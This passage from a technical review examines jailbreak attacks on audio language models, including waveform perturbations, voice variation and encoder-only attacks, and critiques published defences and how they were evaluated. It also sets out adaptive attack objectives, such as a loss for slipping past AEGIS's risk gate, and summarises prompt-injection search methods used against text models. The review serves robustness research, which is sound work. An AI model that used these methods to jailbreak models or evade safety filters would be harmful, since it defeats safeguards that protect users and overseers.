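Attackers can also jailbreak these models without using gradients. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) used synthetic voices to read harmful requests in different languages, accents, emotions and speaking rates, and counted a success if any version worked. Across ten undefended open models, the average attack success rate rose from 7.1% for plain readings to 45.8% with these variations. Training on small waveform perturbations gives no obvious protection against such changes in speech.

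### Sixty-six questions

The test set has 66 harmful recordings, totaling less than two and a half minutes of speech. The adversarially trained model's safety rate of 71.2% corresponds to 47 recordings, with a 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for a proportion measured on a small sample) of 59% to 81%. The safety-tuned model's rate of 48.5% corresponds to 32 recordings, with an interval of 37% to 60%.

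Adversarial training very probably helped on questions like these, but the test measured the size of the effect poorly. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 6 to 38 percentage points, which excludes zero even though the two models' separate intervals overlap slightly. Because both models answered the same questions, counting the questions on which only one of them failed would give a more precise comparison.

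Some of the finer conclusions are based on too few questions. Alexos and colleagues suggest that the smaller model overfits when the mix contains too much benign speech, because its safety rate fell from 33.3% to 19.7%. That is a difference of nine questions, which could be due to chance. The larger model's drop from 47 safe replies to 12 with 25 hours of benign speech is far too large to be due to chance.

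The effective sample may be even smaller. Between 2 and 26 synthetic speakers read each harmful question, and the researchers don't say whether they held out whole questions for testing or only individual recordings. If they held out only recordings, the model could have trained on a test question in another voice, and several of the 66 recordings could contain the same question.

All the test speech is synthetic, because Alexos and colleagues knew of no public set of harmful questions read by people. *SpeechGuard* had used 360 recordings by 15 human speakers. Testing on those recordings would have narrowed the intervals considerably and shown whether the defence works on real voices.

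### A judge that misses a third of unsafe replies

To check the judge, four people labelled 100 question-and-reply pairs, 25 each. The judge found 65% of the replies that they considered unsafe. This share is its recall. Alexos and colleagues don't report its specificity, the share of safe replies that it correctly passed. (The judge in *SpeechGuard* had an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, of over 80%. With a recall of 65%, that score can't exceed 79%.)

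If both error rates are known, an old formula from disease screening recovers the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges:

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{flagged share}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

The judge flagged 28.8% of the adversarially trained model's replies. With a recall of 65% and no false alarms, the true unsafe share is 0.288/0.65, or about 44%. If the judge also wrongly flagged a tenth of the safe replies, the true share is about 34%. The 100% safety rate without an attack is also uncertain, because zero flagged replies out of 66 are compatible with a flagged share of up to about 5.5%, and so with a true unsafe share of up to about 8%.

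The same correction gives an impossible unsafe rate of 135% for the base model, because the judge flagged 87.9% of its replies and 0.879/0.65 is 1.35. A judge that catches only 65% of unsafe replies can't flag 88% of all replies unless it also flags almost every safe one. Its recall on the base model's replies must therefore have been well above 65%, barring sampling error in the two figures.

This weakens Alexos and colleagues' argument that their comparison is fair because the same judge, with the same prompts, graded every model. That argument holds if the judge made the same errors on every model. But suppose it identified 90% of the safety-tuned model's unsafe replies and only 50% of the adversarially trained model's, because those were less blatant. The true unsafe shares would then be 0.515/0.9 and 0.288/0.5, or about 57% and 58%, and the adversarially trained model's advantage would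 disappear. There is no evidence that the judge's detection rates differed this much, but 100 labels pooled over all the models can't rule it out.

Work on text models suggests that this worry is justified. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's replies do worse on replies from other models and defences, and often perform close to chance once an attack has distorted the text. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured recalls from 6% to 65% for three language-model judges and recommends that researchers publish precision and recall on human-labelled replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that one set of labels can correct the figures for several models only if the judge errs equally on all of them, and that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak.

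The 135% may have a simpler explanation. Alexos and colleagues report how many steps each successful attack took, so they presumably judged replies during the attack, as *SpeechGuard* did. A question would then count as unsafe if the judge flagged any one of up to 50 replies. A judge that misses a third of unsafe replies when judging them singly would have up to 50 chances to catch one, and as many to raise a false alarm. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges for customer-service agents, warns that the correction requires recall and the flagged share to be measured on the same unit. Here recall would be measured per reply and the flagged share per question, so the 44% would be too high. People could settle this by labelling the final reply to each of the 66 questions for all three versions of the larger model, which would take only 198 labels.

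### Which weights the training changed

The case seems to concern a hardened speech encoder, but the training may never have touched the encoder. Alexos and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W+\frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

*B* and *A* are narrow matrices, *r* is their shared inner dimension (16 here) and *a* is a scale (10). For a 768 by 768 matrix, training adjusts 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824. The correction applies only to the matrices the developer chooses, and Alexos and colleagues don't say which ones they chose.

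*SpeechGuard* gives a strong hint because its models had the same conformer and the same two settings. In those models, the corrections went into the language model while the encoder stayed frozen. The only other trained parts were the small convolutional network and the weights that average the encoder's layers. If Alexos and colleagues kept this arrangement, their encoder still turns perturbed speech into the same misleading representations, and the rest of the model has been trained to refuse when it receives them. A developer who reused that encoder in another product would then get none of the robustness.

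### Attacks that use only the encoder

Many products combine a public speech encoder with a private language model, so an attacker may have the encoder's gradients and nothing else. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, showed in December 2025 that this can be enough to control what the model hears. They synthesised a spoken command, recorded the encoder's output *H* for it, and searched for one perturbation *δ* that moves the encoder's output for any recording *x* towards *H*:

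$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 0.02}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(E(x+\delta)_t,\,H_t\big)\Big)\right]$$

*E* is the encoder and *T* is the number of frames in its output. The cosine depends only on the directions of the two vectors, and the sum makes the output follow the target frame by frame.

Ziv and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio, computing each perturbation on LibriSpeech and then adding it unchanged to 1,000 recordings from each of three other test sets. An attempt succeeded if the model's transcription matched the command exactly. The average success rate was 92.6% for "Unlock the door", 91.5% for "I will delete your data" and 72.8% for "Hey Qwen". Random noise with the same limit never worked. The attack needed half as much memory as one that also runs through the language model, and its steps were 3.7 times as fast. They compared only the memory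 use and speed of the two attacks, so their results don't show which succeeds more often.

They also do not show a jailbreak. The attack makes the model process the audio as a different sentence, and a model that has learned to refuse a harmful question will presumably also refuse it when a perturbation produces that question. An attacker would need a more useful target. One candidate is the encoder's output for a recording that has already jailbroken another model with the same encoder.

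This loss is useful for testing a defence because it doesn't pass through the language model. Adversarial training may make the language model so confident in its refusals that the gradient towards "Sure" almost vanishes. An end-to-end attack would then stall, but the encoder's gradient would be unaffected. If perturbations found through the encoder jailbreak the model more often than the end-to-end attack does, the model's apparent robustness to the end-to-end attack was due to gradient masking.

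An encoder-only test can't replace the end-to-end one, because it doesn't measure which changes in the encoder's output affect the language model's response. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, and the language model refuses whenever the first is positive. A recording gives (0.05, 1). One perturbation changes this to (−0.05, 1) and causes a harmful answer, though the cosine similarity between the two outputs is 0.995. Another changes it to (1, 0.05), and the model still refuses, though the cosine similarity to the original is only 0.10. The encoder-only test would therefore wrongly rate the second perturbation as more dangerous.

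Developers can also learn different things from the two tests. Ziv and colleagues call for adversarial hardening at the encoder, since safety training later in the model can't correct errors the encoder has already made. Testing only the encoder of Alexos and colleagues' model, before and after the training, would show whether the training hardened it. If the two results are identical, all the robustness is in the later parts of the model and may be lost if someone replaces the language model or tunes it for a new task.

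### Later defences and the missing re-test

Nobody appears to have published an independent re-test of Alexos and colleagues' defence. Feng and colleagues' survey lists it first among the training-based defences, but their experiments cover only an input filter and a defensive prompt. *AEGIS* (2026) compares a new defence on Qwen2-Audio with four others, two of which involve training, but Alexos and colleagues' method is not among them.

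Later training-based work has mostly stopped running PGD on the waveform. Feng and colleagues describe two other methods. SEA trains on synthetic embeddings that imitate malicious inputs, so it needs no harmful recordings. The second method reshapes the model's internal representations so that it refuses harmful requests without refusing too many benign ones. *Rebellion* (2025) trains audio models that reason before they answer. One attack it considers, AdvWave, uses the model's weights to optimise noise added after the question, so that the model skips its reasoning and begins its answer with "Sure", again a single agreeing opening.

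A re-test would probably have to start by repeating the training. Peri and colleagues withheld the *SpeechGuard* models and training data for fear of misuse, and Alexos and colleagues do not announce a release of theirs. But a university group could repeat the training. The encoder and the larger language model together have about 3.3 billion parameters, the fine-tuning ran on eight graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each, and the harmful speech was made with speech synthesisers that anyone can download.

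## Defences added to audio language models without retraining

Alexos and colleagues had to retrain their models. Four other defences from 2025 and 2026 leave a model's original weights unchanged and alter either the sound it receives or its activations, the numbers its layers pass on as it processes a recording. This takes much less computing than adversarial training, and a developer can add such a defence to a model already in use. Only the developers of ALMGuard, one of the four, report an attack recomputed with the defence switched on, and that attack regained most of its success.

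### SPIRIT and the clean copy

In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) began by recording 246 harmful requests in three synthetic voices and running PGD on the recordings for up to 1,000 steps to push the model towards an agreeing reply. The attack succeeded on 79.5% of recordings with Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% with LLaMA-Omni, another open model. Clean recordings never succeeded, and neither did recordings with random noise, although the noise's per-sample limit was about twice the attack's.

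SPIRIT compares each neuron's activation on the clean and attacked versions of a recording and picks the few per cent of neurons whose activations differ most. It then replaces those activations with the clean values (patching), adds 1 to them, or sets them to zero. The neurons can be in the speech encoder or the language model. The results below are for Qwen2-Audio. The chat score rates answers to harmless questions from 1 to 10.

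| Defence | Attacks stopped | Chat score | Word error rate, clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% |
| White noise | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.25% |
| Denoiser alone | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.40% |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 99.9% | 6.41 | 2.86% |
| Patching 20% of language-model neurons | 99.1% | 6.83 | 3.66% |
| Adding 1 to 0.1% of encoder neurons | 100% | 5.97 | 85.93% |

Djanibekov and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their scoring, which is visible in the last row. They looked for set phrases in the replies, so garbled output from a broken model counted as safe.

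Djanibekov and colleagues mainly claim that patching makes the model up to 99% robust with almost no loss of usefulness. But the safety figures in the first column come from patching with the original, unattacked recording, which a real defender doesn't have. A deployed version would have to use a denoised copy of whatever the attacker sent. The usefulness figures in the other two columns come from patching with such a copy, so the safety and usefulness figures describe two different systems. If SPIRIT replaced every activation in the network with its clean value, the model would be answering the clean recording, which it refuses anyway. The experiment is better evidence of where the attack acts inside the model than of how well a usable defence would work.

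Djanibekov and colleagues also did not recompute the attack for the patched model. They tested it with recordings optimised against the undefended model, which is a transferred attack. They nevertheless conclude that SPIRIT withstands an attacker who can backpropagate through the target, and that this makes tests with transferred attacks unnecessary.

The white-noise row suggests that those recordings were fragile. In *SpeechGuard*, noise also stopped nearly all attacks of this kind until the attacker accounted for it. An attacker adapting to SPIRIT in a comparable way would look for a perturbation that survives the denoiser, because it would then affect the "clean" activations too.

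### ALMGuard's protective pattern

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, used an adversarial attack for defence. They ran PGD to find a single pattern *δ* that makes the model refuse, and added it to the mel spectrogram *M*(*x*) of every incoming recording:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(f(M(x)+m\odot\delta),\,y_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert m\odot\delta\rVert_\infty\le 0.5$$

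Here *x* is a jailbreak recording and *y*_ref is a fixed refusal. The mask *m* confines the pattern to certain frequency bands. For each band, Jin and colleagues divided the refusal loss's sensitivity to changes in that band by the transcription loss's sensitivity. For most models, they kept the 48 of the 128 bands with the highest ratios. On Qwen2-Audio, the pattern raised the word error rate from 6.85% to 8.70% with the mask and to 26.85% without it.

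ALMGuard lowered the average success rate of the six attacks tested from 41.6% to 14.6%. The abstract's figure of 4.6%, an average across four models, is only for AdvWave, an attack that adds optimised noise after the question and succeeded 53.5% of the time without a defence. ALMGuard did least against persuasive scripts read aloud, lowering their success rate from 41.2% to 36.0%.

None of these attacks accounted for the defence. In another test on LLaMA-Omni, Jin and colleagues gave the attacker the protective pattern and added it to the input at every step of AdvWave's optimisation. They report that ALMGuard reduced the attack success rate by only 11.9% from the original attack's 78.1%. The remaining success rate is about 66% if they mean percentage points, or 69% if they mean a relative reduction. When the attacker was unaware of the defence, the success rate on the same model was 2.9%.

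The collapse is unsurprising because the pattern, once the attacker knows it, is a constant added to the features. It adds no randomness and does not block gradients, so the protected model is as easy to differentiate as the original.

ALMGuard did better than the five other defences Jin and colleagues tested, against which attacks of the same kind succeeded more than 70% of the time, although each figure comes from a single run. They describe ALMGuard's result as strong robustness to adaptive attacks, but a defence that fails about two times in three is not strongly robust. They did, however, run the test that the other three teams left out. Without it, the only figure for AdvWave on that model would have been 2.9%.

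### SARSteer and an attack that did worse than none

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) push the model's activations towards refusal. They first tried to find a refusal direction from the recordings, by subtracting the average activation for harmful speech from the average for benign speech. On Qwen2-Audio, adding this difference to the activations raised the success rate of harmful requests from 51.6% to 84.0%.

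They therefore derived the direction from text. They ran 100 harmful recordings through the model twice, once with the sentence "I cannot assist with that" appended to the written prompt, and subtracted one average activation from the other. Because the resulting vector *v* could also make the model refuse harmless requests, they removed the part that lies along the ten directions *U* in which activations for benign recordings vary most:

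$$v=\mu_{\text{with refusal}}-\mu_{\text{without}},\qquad v_\perp=(I-UU^{\top})\,v,\qquad h'=h+0.1\,v_\perp$$

If *v* were (3, 4) and benign activations varied mainly along the first axis, only (0, 4) would remain. For every recording, SARSteer adds a tenth of the remaining vector to the activation *h* at each layer.

On plain harmful speech, SARSteer lowered the success rate from 51.6% to 10.8%. Lin and colleagues then tested several attacks:

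| Model | Input | No defence | SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Plain harmful speech | 51.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | With random noise | 27.2% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | With a PGD perturbation | 24.4% | 6.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | Plain harmful speech | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | PAIR, read aloud | 58.0% | 10.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | GCG, read aloud | 14.0% | 6.0% |

The optimised attack, PGD, wasn't working even without SARSteer, so the fourfold drop in the PGD row doesn't show how well SARSteer resists an effective one. PGD could change each sample by up to 0.005 of full scale, a limit that also allows leaving the audio unchanged. The best attack within that limit must therefore succeed at least as often as plain speech, which succeeded 51.6% of the time on the undefended model. PGD succeeded less than half as often as plain speech, and slightly less often than random noise. With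 250 recordings, PGD and noise differ by only seven successes, which could be chance, but PGD and plain speech differ by 68.

The drop to 6.0% therefore can't show that SARSteer resists PGD. Plain speech succeeds against the protected model 10.8% of the time, so here, too, an attacker would do better not to alter the recording. The true worst-case success rate within the limit is at least 10.8%.

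Lin and colleagues say the rates are low because the perturbations damage the speech, so the model understands fewer of the harmful requests. That is a reasonable explanation for the random noise but not for the PGD result, because a working attack searches for changes that make the harmful answer more likely, and garbling the question makes it less likely. Waveform attacks with much larger limits also succeed on the same model. Djanibekov and colleagues allowed ten times as much change per sample and reached 79.5%, and a version of AdvWave in the ALMGuard tests reached 80.8% with six times as much. The questions and judges differed, but if loudness were the problem, those attacks should have succeeded less often.

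More likely causes are too few steps, an unsuitable step size, a poor target reply or a fault in the gradient. Lin and colleagues state the perturbation limit but none of these settings. Such a failure already shows on the undefended model, so a tester can catch it before running the three checks for gradient masking that Pal and colleagues used. The tester only needs to report results for plain speech and random noise beside those for the attack, as Djanibekov and colleagues did.

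Lin and colleagues adapted two attacks on text models for use against Kimi-Audio. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a second language model keeps rewriting a request, for example as role-play or an academic question, until the target answers it. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses gradients to find a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a request. In both cases, a speech synthesiser read the finished text aloud.

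GCG fails the same check as PGD, succeeding 14.0% of the time against 15.6% for plain speech. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the conversion to audio, which distorts the optimised string. PAIR nearly quadrupled the success rate of plain speech, so the best evidence for SARSteer is that it reduced PAIR's success rate from 58.0% to 10.0%. But that result rests on 50 recordings, and five successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 21%.

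Lin and colleagues call PAIR and GCG adaptive, but they do not report running PAIR, GCG or PGD with the steering switched on. An adaptive PAIR would use the steered model's refusals to guide each rewrite of the prompt. An adaptive PGD would need little new code, because the gradient can still be computed exactly after a constant vector is added to the activations.

The judging was careful. People labelled 500 replies without knowing which model or defence had produced them, and the automatic judge had flagged 183 of the 186 they considered unsafe. It also flagged 43 safe replies, mostly refusals that went on to discuss the topic harmlessly. Lin and colleagues conclude that their attack success rates are upper bounds, which is roughly true for the recordings they played, but a stronger attack could raise the rates.

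### AEGIS and unseen benchmarks

*AEGIS* starts from the finding that a simple classifier could still tell successful jailbreak recordings from benign ones in the middle layers of six models. The probability of a refusal nevertheless stayed near zero in the later layers, so information about the risk appeared to be present without triggering a refusal.

The defence therefore adds a small network, the gate, that reads one middle layer and produces a risk score *g* between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, AEGIS switches on low-rank corrections in the later layers:

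$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,g\,B\big(A(h)\big)$$

It then raises the strength *α* until the model's output meets a set criterion for refusal. The original weights stay frozen, but the gate and the matrices *A* and *B* need training on harmful and benign examples, so AEGIS requires training, unlike SARSteer.

Averaged over six models and three benchmarks, AEGIS cut the share of unsafe replies from 17.9% to 0.4%. Its developers also left each benchmark out of training in turn and tested on it, to check that AEGIS had not just learned the benchmarks. The average share of unsafe replies was then 2.6%, though Voxtral Small still gave unsafe replies to 13.2% of one unseen benchmark, down from 22.8%.

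This is a good test of generalisation. The unseen benchmark contains kinds of jailbreak that the gate never trained on, and the gate recognises most of them. But whoever made those recordings finished them without knowing about AEGIS and had no reason to keep the risk score low. An informed attacker would look for the rare recordings that get past the gate, and a benchmark may contain none of them. With *y*_harm as the harmful reply, one suitable objective is

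$$\min_{\delta}\;L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{harm}}\big)+\lambda\,g(x+\delta)$$

If the second term brings the score below the threshold, the corrections stay off and the attacker faces the undefended model. The aware attacker got past DGAP, the deepfake detector's purifier, in a similar way. The AEGIS paper acknowledges that it did not test adaptive attacks on the defence itself.

ALMGuard's theory depends on the same distinction. Jin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *a*, the average loss *R* on future jailbreaks is close to the average *R̂* on *n* known ones:

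$$R\le\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/a)}{2n}}$$

Jin and colleagues present the theorem as a reason to expect protection against unseen attacks. But it assumes that future recordings come from the same distribution as the known ones, whereas an informed attacker picks recordings that defeat the defensive pattern. It also assumes that the pattern was chosen independently of the known recordings, but Jin and colleagues optimised theirs on those recordings.

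Fixed benchmarks are still useful for comparing defences. The AEGIS paper compares AEGIS with ALMGuard and SARSteer on Qwen2-Audio, after retraining the other two on its own data. The table's first three columns give the share of unsafe replies, and for each one AEGIS was trained without the benchmark being tested.

| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Added refusals of benign requests |
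|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | – |
| ALMGuard | 13.1% | 22.7% | 43.6% | +12.0 points |
| SARSteer | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | +41.6 points |
| AEGIS | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 points |

ALMGuard gave no protection in this test, and SARSteer gave protection but greatly increased refusals. Qwen2-Audio refused 36.8% of the benign requests without a defence and 78.4% with SARSteer. A rival team retrained the versions of the defences tested here, which may perform worse than the originals, but the results still suggest that neither defence's published figures carry over reliably to new data.

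Feng and colleagues' comparison of ten open models similarly uses varied readings of harmful requests, which need no access to the model's weights. It can rank the models by how often these readings succeed, and show whether an input filter stops more of them than a defensive prompt does. The model or defence with the lowest success rate may still be unsafe, because somebody may find a reading that works better. The rates also depend on how many versions of each request the tester tries, since a request counts as a success if any version works. Even the ranking may not hold against informed attackers, as Nafez and colleagues found with their trained recognisers.

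### When leaving out the adaptive test is reasonable

One understandable reason researchers don't run adaptive attacks is the amount of computation required. AdvWave takes up to 3,000 steps per recording, and Jin and colleagues said they ran each experiment only once because of the computation involved. Djanibekov and colleagues needed about a day on two graphics cards to attack Qwen2-Audio with one of their eight categories of request, and SPIRIT triples the computation for every reply.

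Researchers can also argue that real attackers rarely have the model's weights. Someone who wants to misuse a commercial voice assistant can send it recordings and listen to the answers, but can't compute a gradient. Leaving out white-box attacks is sound if the company keeps both the weights and the defence private and claims only that the service resists such outsiders. The test should still let the attacker learn from the protected service's replies, as PAIR does, and researchers should report how many attempts they allowed. Replaying recordings made for an unprotected model doesn't test the defence against an outsider who tries again after a refusal.

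That argument doesn't fit these four defences well. All four teams tested models whose weights anyone can download, and the code for ALMGuard, SARSteer and AEGIS is public. An attacker can run the protected model on their own hardware and compute as many gradients as they like.

Computing time isn't much of an obstacle to testing ALMGuard or SARSteer either, since each only adds a fixed quantity that barely lengthens an attack step. SPIRIT takes longer to attack, but a small sample would be enough. Even if Djanibekov and colleagues' day of computing covered only one voice, or about 31 recordings, attacking 50 recordings through the defence at three times the computing time per recording would take about five days.

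## How the cases compare and what an evaluation should report

The table below lists 17 published robustness results, each with the strongest later attack on the same defence. The second row is a detector of adversarial speech from *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018). A result "held" if a stronger attack within the same threat model changed it by less than ten percentage points. It "shrank" if the change was larger but the defence still helped, and it "failed" if little or no protection remained.

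| Defence | First test | Strongest later test | Who ran the later test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | No targeted attack worked | PGD on a speaker recogniser: 0% accuracy | Chen and colleagues | Failed within its threat model, on another task |
| Temporal-dependency detector | AUC of 0.93 to 0.94 | Fooled every time | Tramèr and colleagues | Failed within its threat model |
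| WaveGuard, mel inversion | AUC of 0.97 at the lowest noise limit | None that measured detection | – | Not re-tested |
| Hybrid adversarial training | 78.5% accuracy | None | – | Not re-tested |
| Adversarial training of AudioNet | 53.8% accuracy | Tuned PGD: 47.0%; Kenansville: 0.03% | Same team | Held; failed outside its threat model |
| The same with FeCo | 85.5% accuracy | Tuned PGD: 60.6% | Same team | Shrank |
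| Smoothed DeepSpeech2 | 43% word error rate at 30 dB | None | – | Not re-tested |
| AudioPure | 84% accuracy | Vocoder attack on Whisper: 70.9% word error rate | Liao and colleagues | Failed outside its threat model |
| DGAP | 4.3% equal error rate | Aware attacker: 25.0% | Same team | Shrank |
| Adversarially trained Whisper-small | 8.7% word error rate, transferred PGD | Transferred VMI-FGSM: 30.3%; vocoder attack: 71.3% | Same team | Shrank; failed outside its threat model |
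| TransferBreaker | 24.2% word error rate, attack from the public model | Surrogate trained the same way: 44.1% | Same team | Shrank |
| Stabilised wav2vec2 | 73.1% accuracy on spoken commands | Four attacks together: 66.7% | Same team | Held |
| Alexos and colleagues' language model | 71.2% safe replies | None | – | Not re-tested |
| SPIRIT | Stopped 99.9% of attacks | None | – | Not re-tested |
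| ALMGuard | 2.9% attack success rate | Attacker knew the pattern: 66% to 69% | Same team | Failed within its threat model |
| SARSteer | 6.0% attack success rate | Fixed benchmarks only | AEGIS's developers | Not re-tested |
| AEGIS | 0.4% unsafe replies | None | – | Not re-tested |

Seven of the 17 defences have never been tested against a stronger attack. In seven of the other ten cases, the team that published the first figure also ran the stronger test. Outsiders attacked only MP3 compression, the temporal-dependency detector and AudioPure, and all three defences failed. That is a small sample, and researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work. Still, no outside team has tested either of the two results that held.

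### A detector that passed its developers' adaptive tests

The temporal-dependency detector is the only speech defence among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. It flags a recording if the transcript of its opening alone differs from the corresponding part of the full transcript. One adversarial recording was transcribed as "hey google" in full, but its first half alone was transcribed as "he is". When it used the first half of each recording, the detector reached an AUC of 0.930 on LibriSpeech and 0.936 on Common Voice.

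Yang and colleagues took adaptive attacks seriously. In the same paper, they adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack to rounding, smoothing and resampling, and it succeeded on 90% to 100% of recordings. They then tried three attacks on their own detector:

- The segment attack perturbed only the part before the cut. It worked on 2% of recordings.
- The concatenation attack perturbed the two parts separately and joined them. The recogniser transcribed the joined recording as something else.
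- The combination attack added the loss for the full recording to the loss for its first part. When the attacker and the detector both cut at the halfway point, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.64, depending on how the detector compared the transcripts.

The third attack nearly defeated the detector, so the remaining protection had to come from keeping the cut secret from the attacker. When the detector chose the cut at random and the attacker prepared for only one cut, the AUC was 0.78 to 0.89. Yang and colleagues concluded that the random version was robust.

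Tramèr and colleagues suspected a mistake because the attack often failed even with no limit on loudness, which would let an attacker simply replace the recording. The attack code was not public, so they wrote their own version. It pushed the full transcript towards the target phrase and the partial transcripts, from cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording, towards the opening of that phrase, all at once. The result also worked for cuts in between.

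This attack always succeeded, and its median perturbation peaked at 46 units on the 16-bit scale, only about 1 dB louder than the 41 units for an undefended recogniser. The attacker needs to differentiate only the losses of the two transcripts. This avoids the detector's comparison step, which is not differentiable and which Yang and colleagues had argued made the detector hard to attack.

### Why some results held and others did not

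ALMGuard and DGAP did well against attackers who ignored them but much worse against attackers who accounted for them. Knowledge of the defence doesn't explain every drop in performance. MP3 compression failed against a PGD attack that ignored the codec but kept running after the first wrong answer. The first attacks on FeCo and the temporal-dependency detector both accounted for the defence, but the FeCo attack had noisy gradients and the detector attack probably had an implementation error.

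Both results that held up come from models whose developers changed the weights and added nothing random or non-differentiable. Testers could compute exact gradients from the start, so a well-run first attack left less room for later attacks to lower the measured accuracy. The models aren't necessarily highly robust. AudioNet kept only 47.0% accuracy, though this was close to the first published figure.

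Adding another defence to adversarial training can make it hard to tell how much each part contributes. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the added component had weakened the attack used in training. One image defence averaged a classifier's answers over mixtures of the input with other images. Its developers reported about 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack and 63.4% under one that ignored the defence. Tramèr and colleagues found these figures suspiciously close. Their own attack, optimised through the mixing step, reduced accuracy to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% for the same model without the defence.

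Tuning PGD better would not have revealed the failures outside the threat models, because Kenansville and the vocoder attack don't make small changes to the waveform.

### Where the reporting standards come from

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini and colleagues (2019), contains the most detailed checklist. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations. They warned against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences do not meet them all. They also estimated that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-evaluated earlier ones.

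A year later, Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have broken all thirteen of the defences they examined, so a checklist is not enough and a tester has to study each defence. Their attacks were still simpler than those the developers had tried. They usually used gradient descent through the whole defence on a well-chosen loss, with extra terms only when the simple version failed.

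*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to text language models. It attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email). Each defence reworded the prompt, retrained the model, filtered its inputs or outputs, or relied on information hidden from the attacker.

They chose the attack most likely to work on each defence from four families:

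- *Gradients.* A search over tokens, guided by the model's gradients, which they used on only one defence.
- *Reinforcement learning.* An attacking language model proposed a text, saw the response and a score, and tried again for five rounds. It did this in 32 separate sessions per example and learned from the results.
- *Evolutionary search.* A language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries.
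- *People.* More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates near zero, and the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter, did better, but the search succeeded against it 71% of the time. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when it had a description.

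Nasr and colleagues also ran the attacks on undefended models. A standard, fixed prompt-injection template never worked on undefended GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who tested a new defence on that model with only the template would have reported perfect protection, even if the defence did nothing.

People and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

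The text results don't transfer directly to audio. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable because text consists of discrete tokens. A waveform can change by tiny amounts, which makes PGD much more effective there. But an audio language model understands what people say, so an attacker can also use persuasion. A tester therefore has to try both kinds of attack.

Nasr and colleagues observe that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when developers optimise the perturbations during training, and only against the kind of attack used in training. Training on a fixed collection of old attacks failed in their tests. Alexos and colleagues recomputed their perturbations during training, so their defence avoids this weakness.

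### What to report for audio

The following list adapts these standards to speech models.

1. *State the threat model, and give the budget in decibels.* Without a threat model, nobody can refute the claim. Nafez and colleagues matched the limit to each recording's loudness by dividing its root-mean-square level by 22.4, which guarantees a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB. Developers may assume that the weights are secret, but they should still assume that the attacker knows the training method, as Nafez and colleagues did for TransferBreaker.

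2. *Check the gradients through the front end.* A missing gradient makes any encoder look robust, so run a numerical check and attack an undefended model first.

3. *Attack the defended weights.* *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) describes four attacks computed on wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, and none of them transferred to an ordinary Whisper-small. Giving the attack the correct transcript didn't help. A defended Whisper that survived the same recordings would have shown nothing. Transferred attacks are still worth running as a check for gradient masking.

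4. *Plot the results against the number of steps, the step size and the number of random draws.* Tramèr and colleagues attacked an ensemble of image classifiers with a published accuracy of 48%. Tripling the step size lowered it to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%. Three repetitions, a different kind of attack and a few more repetitions brought it to zero. For a random defence, the tester should first confirm that the attack works with the random choices fixed.

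5. *Use several losses and random starts.* A loss can be easy to minimise and still be a poor guide to success. For example, an attack can make "Sure" a likely first word even though the model goes on to refuse. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least ten starting points.

6. *Report the worst result for each recording across all attacks.* Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 40% of recordings. Reporting them separately gives 60% accuracy twice, but if they succeed on different recordings, the true figure is at most 20%. For transcripts, the tester should keep the version with the most errors. If the defence is random, the chosen recordings need another run with new random draws, because some will have looked worst only by chance.

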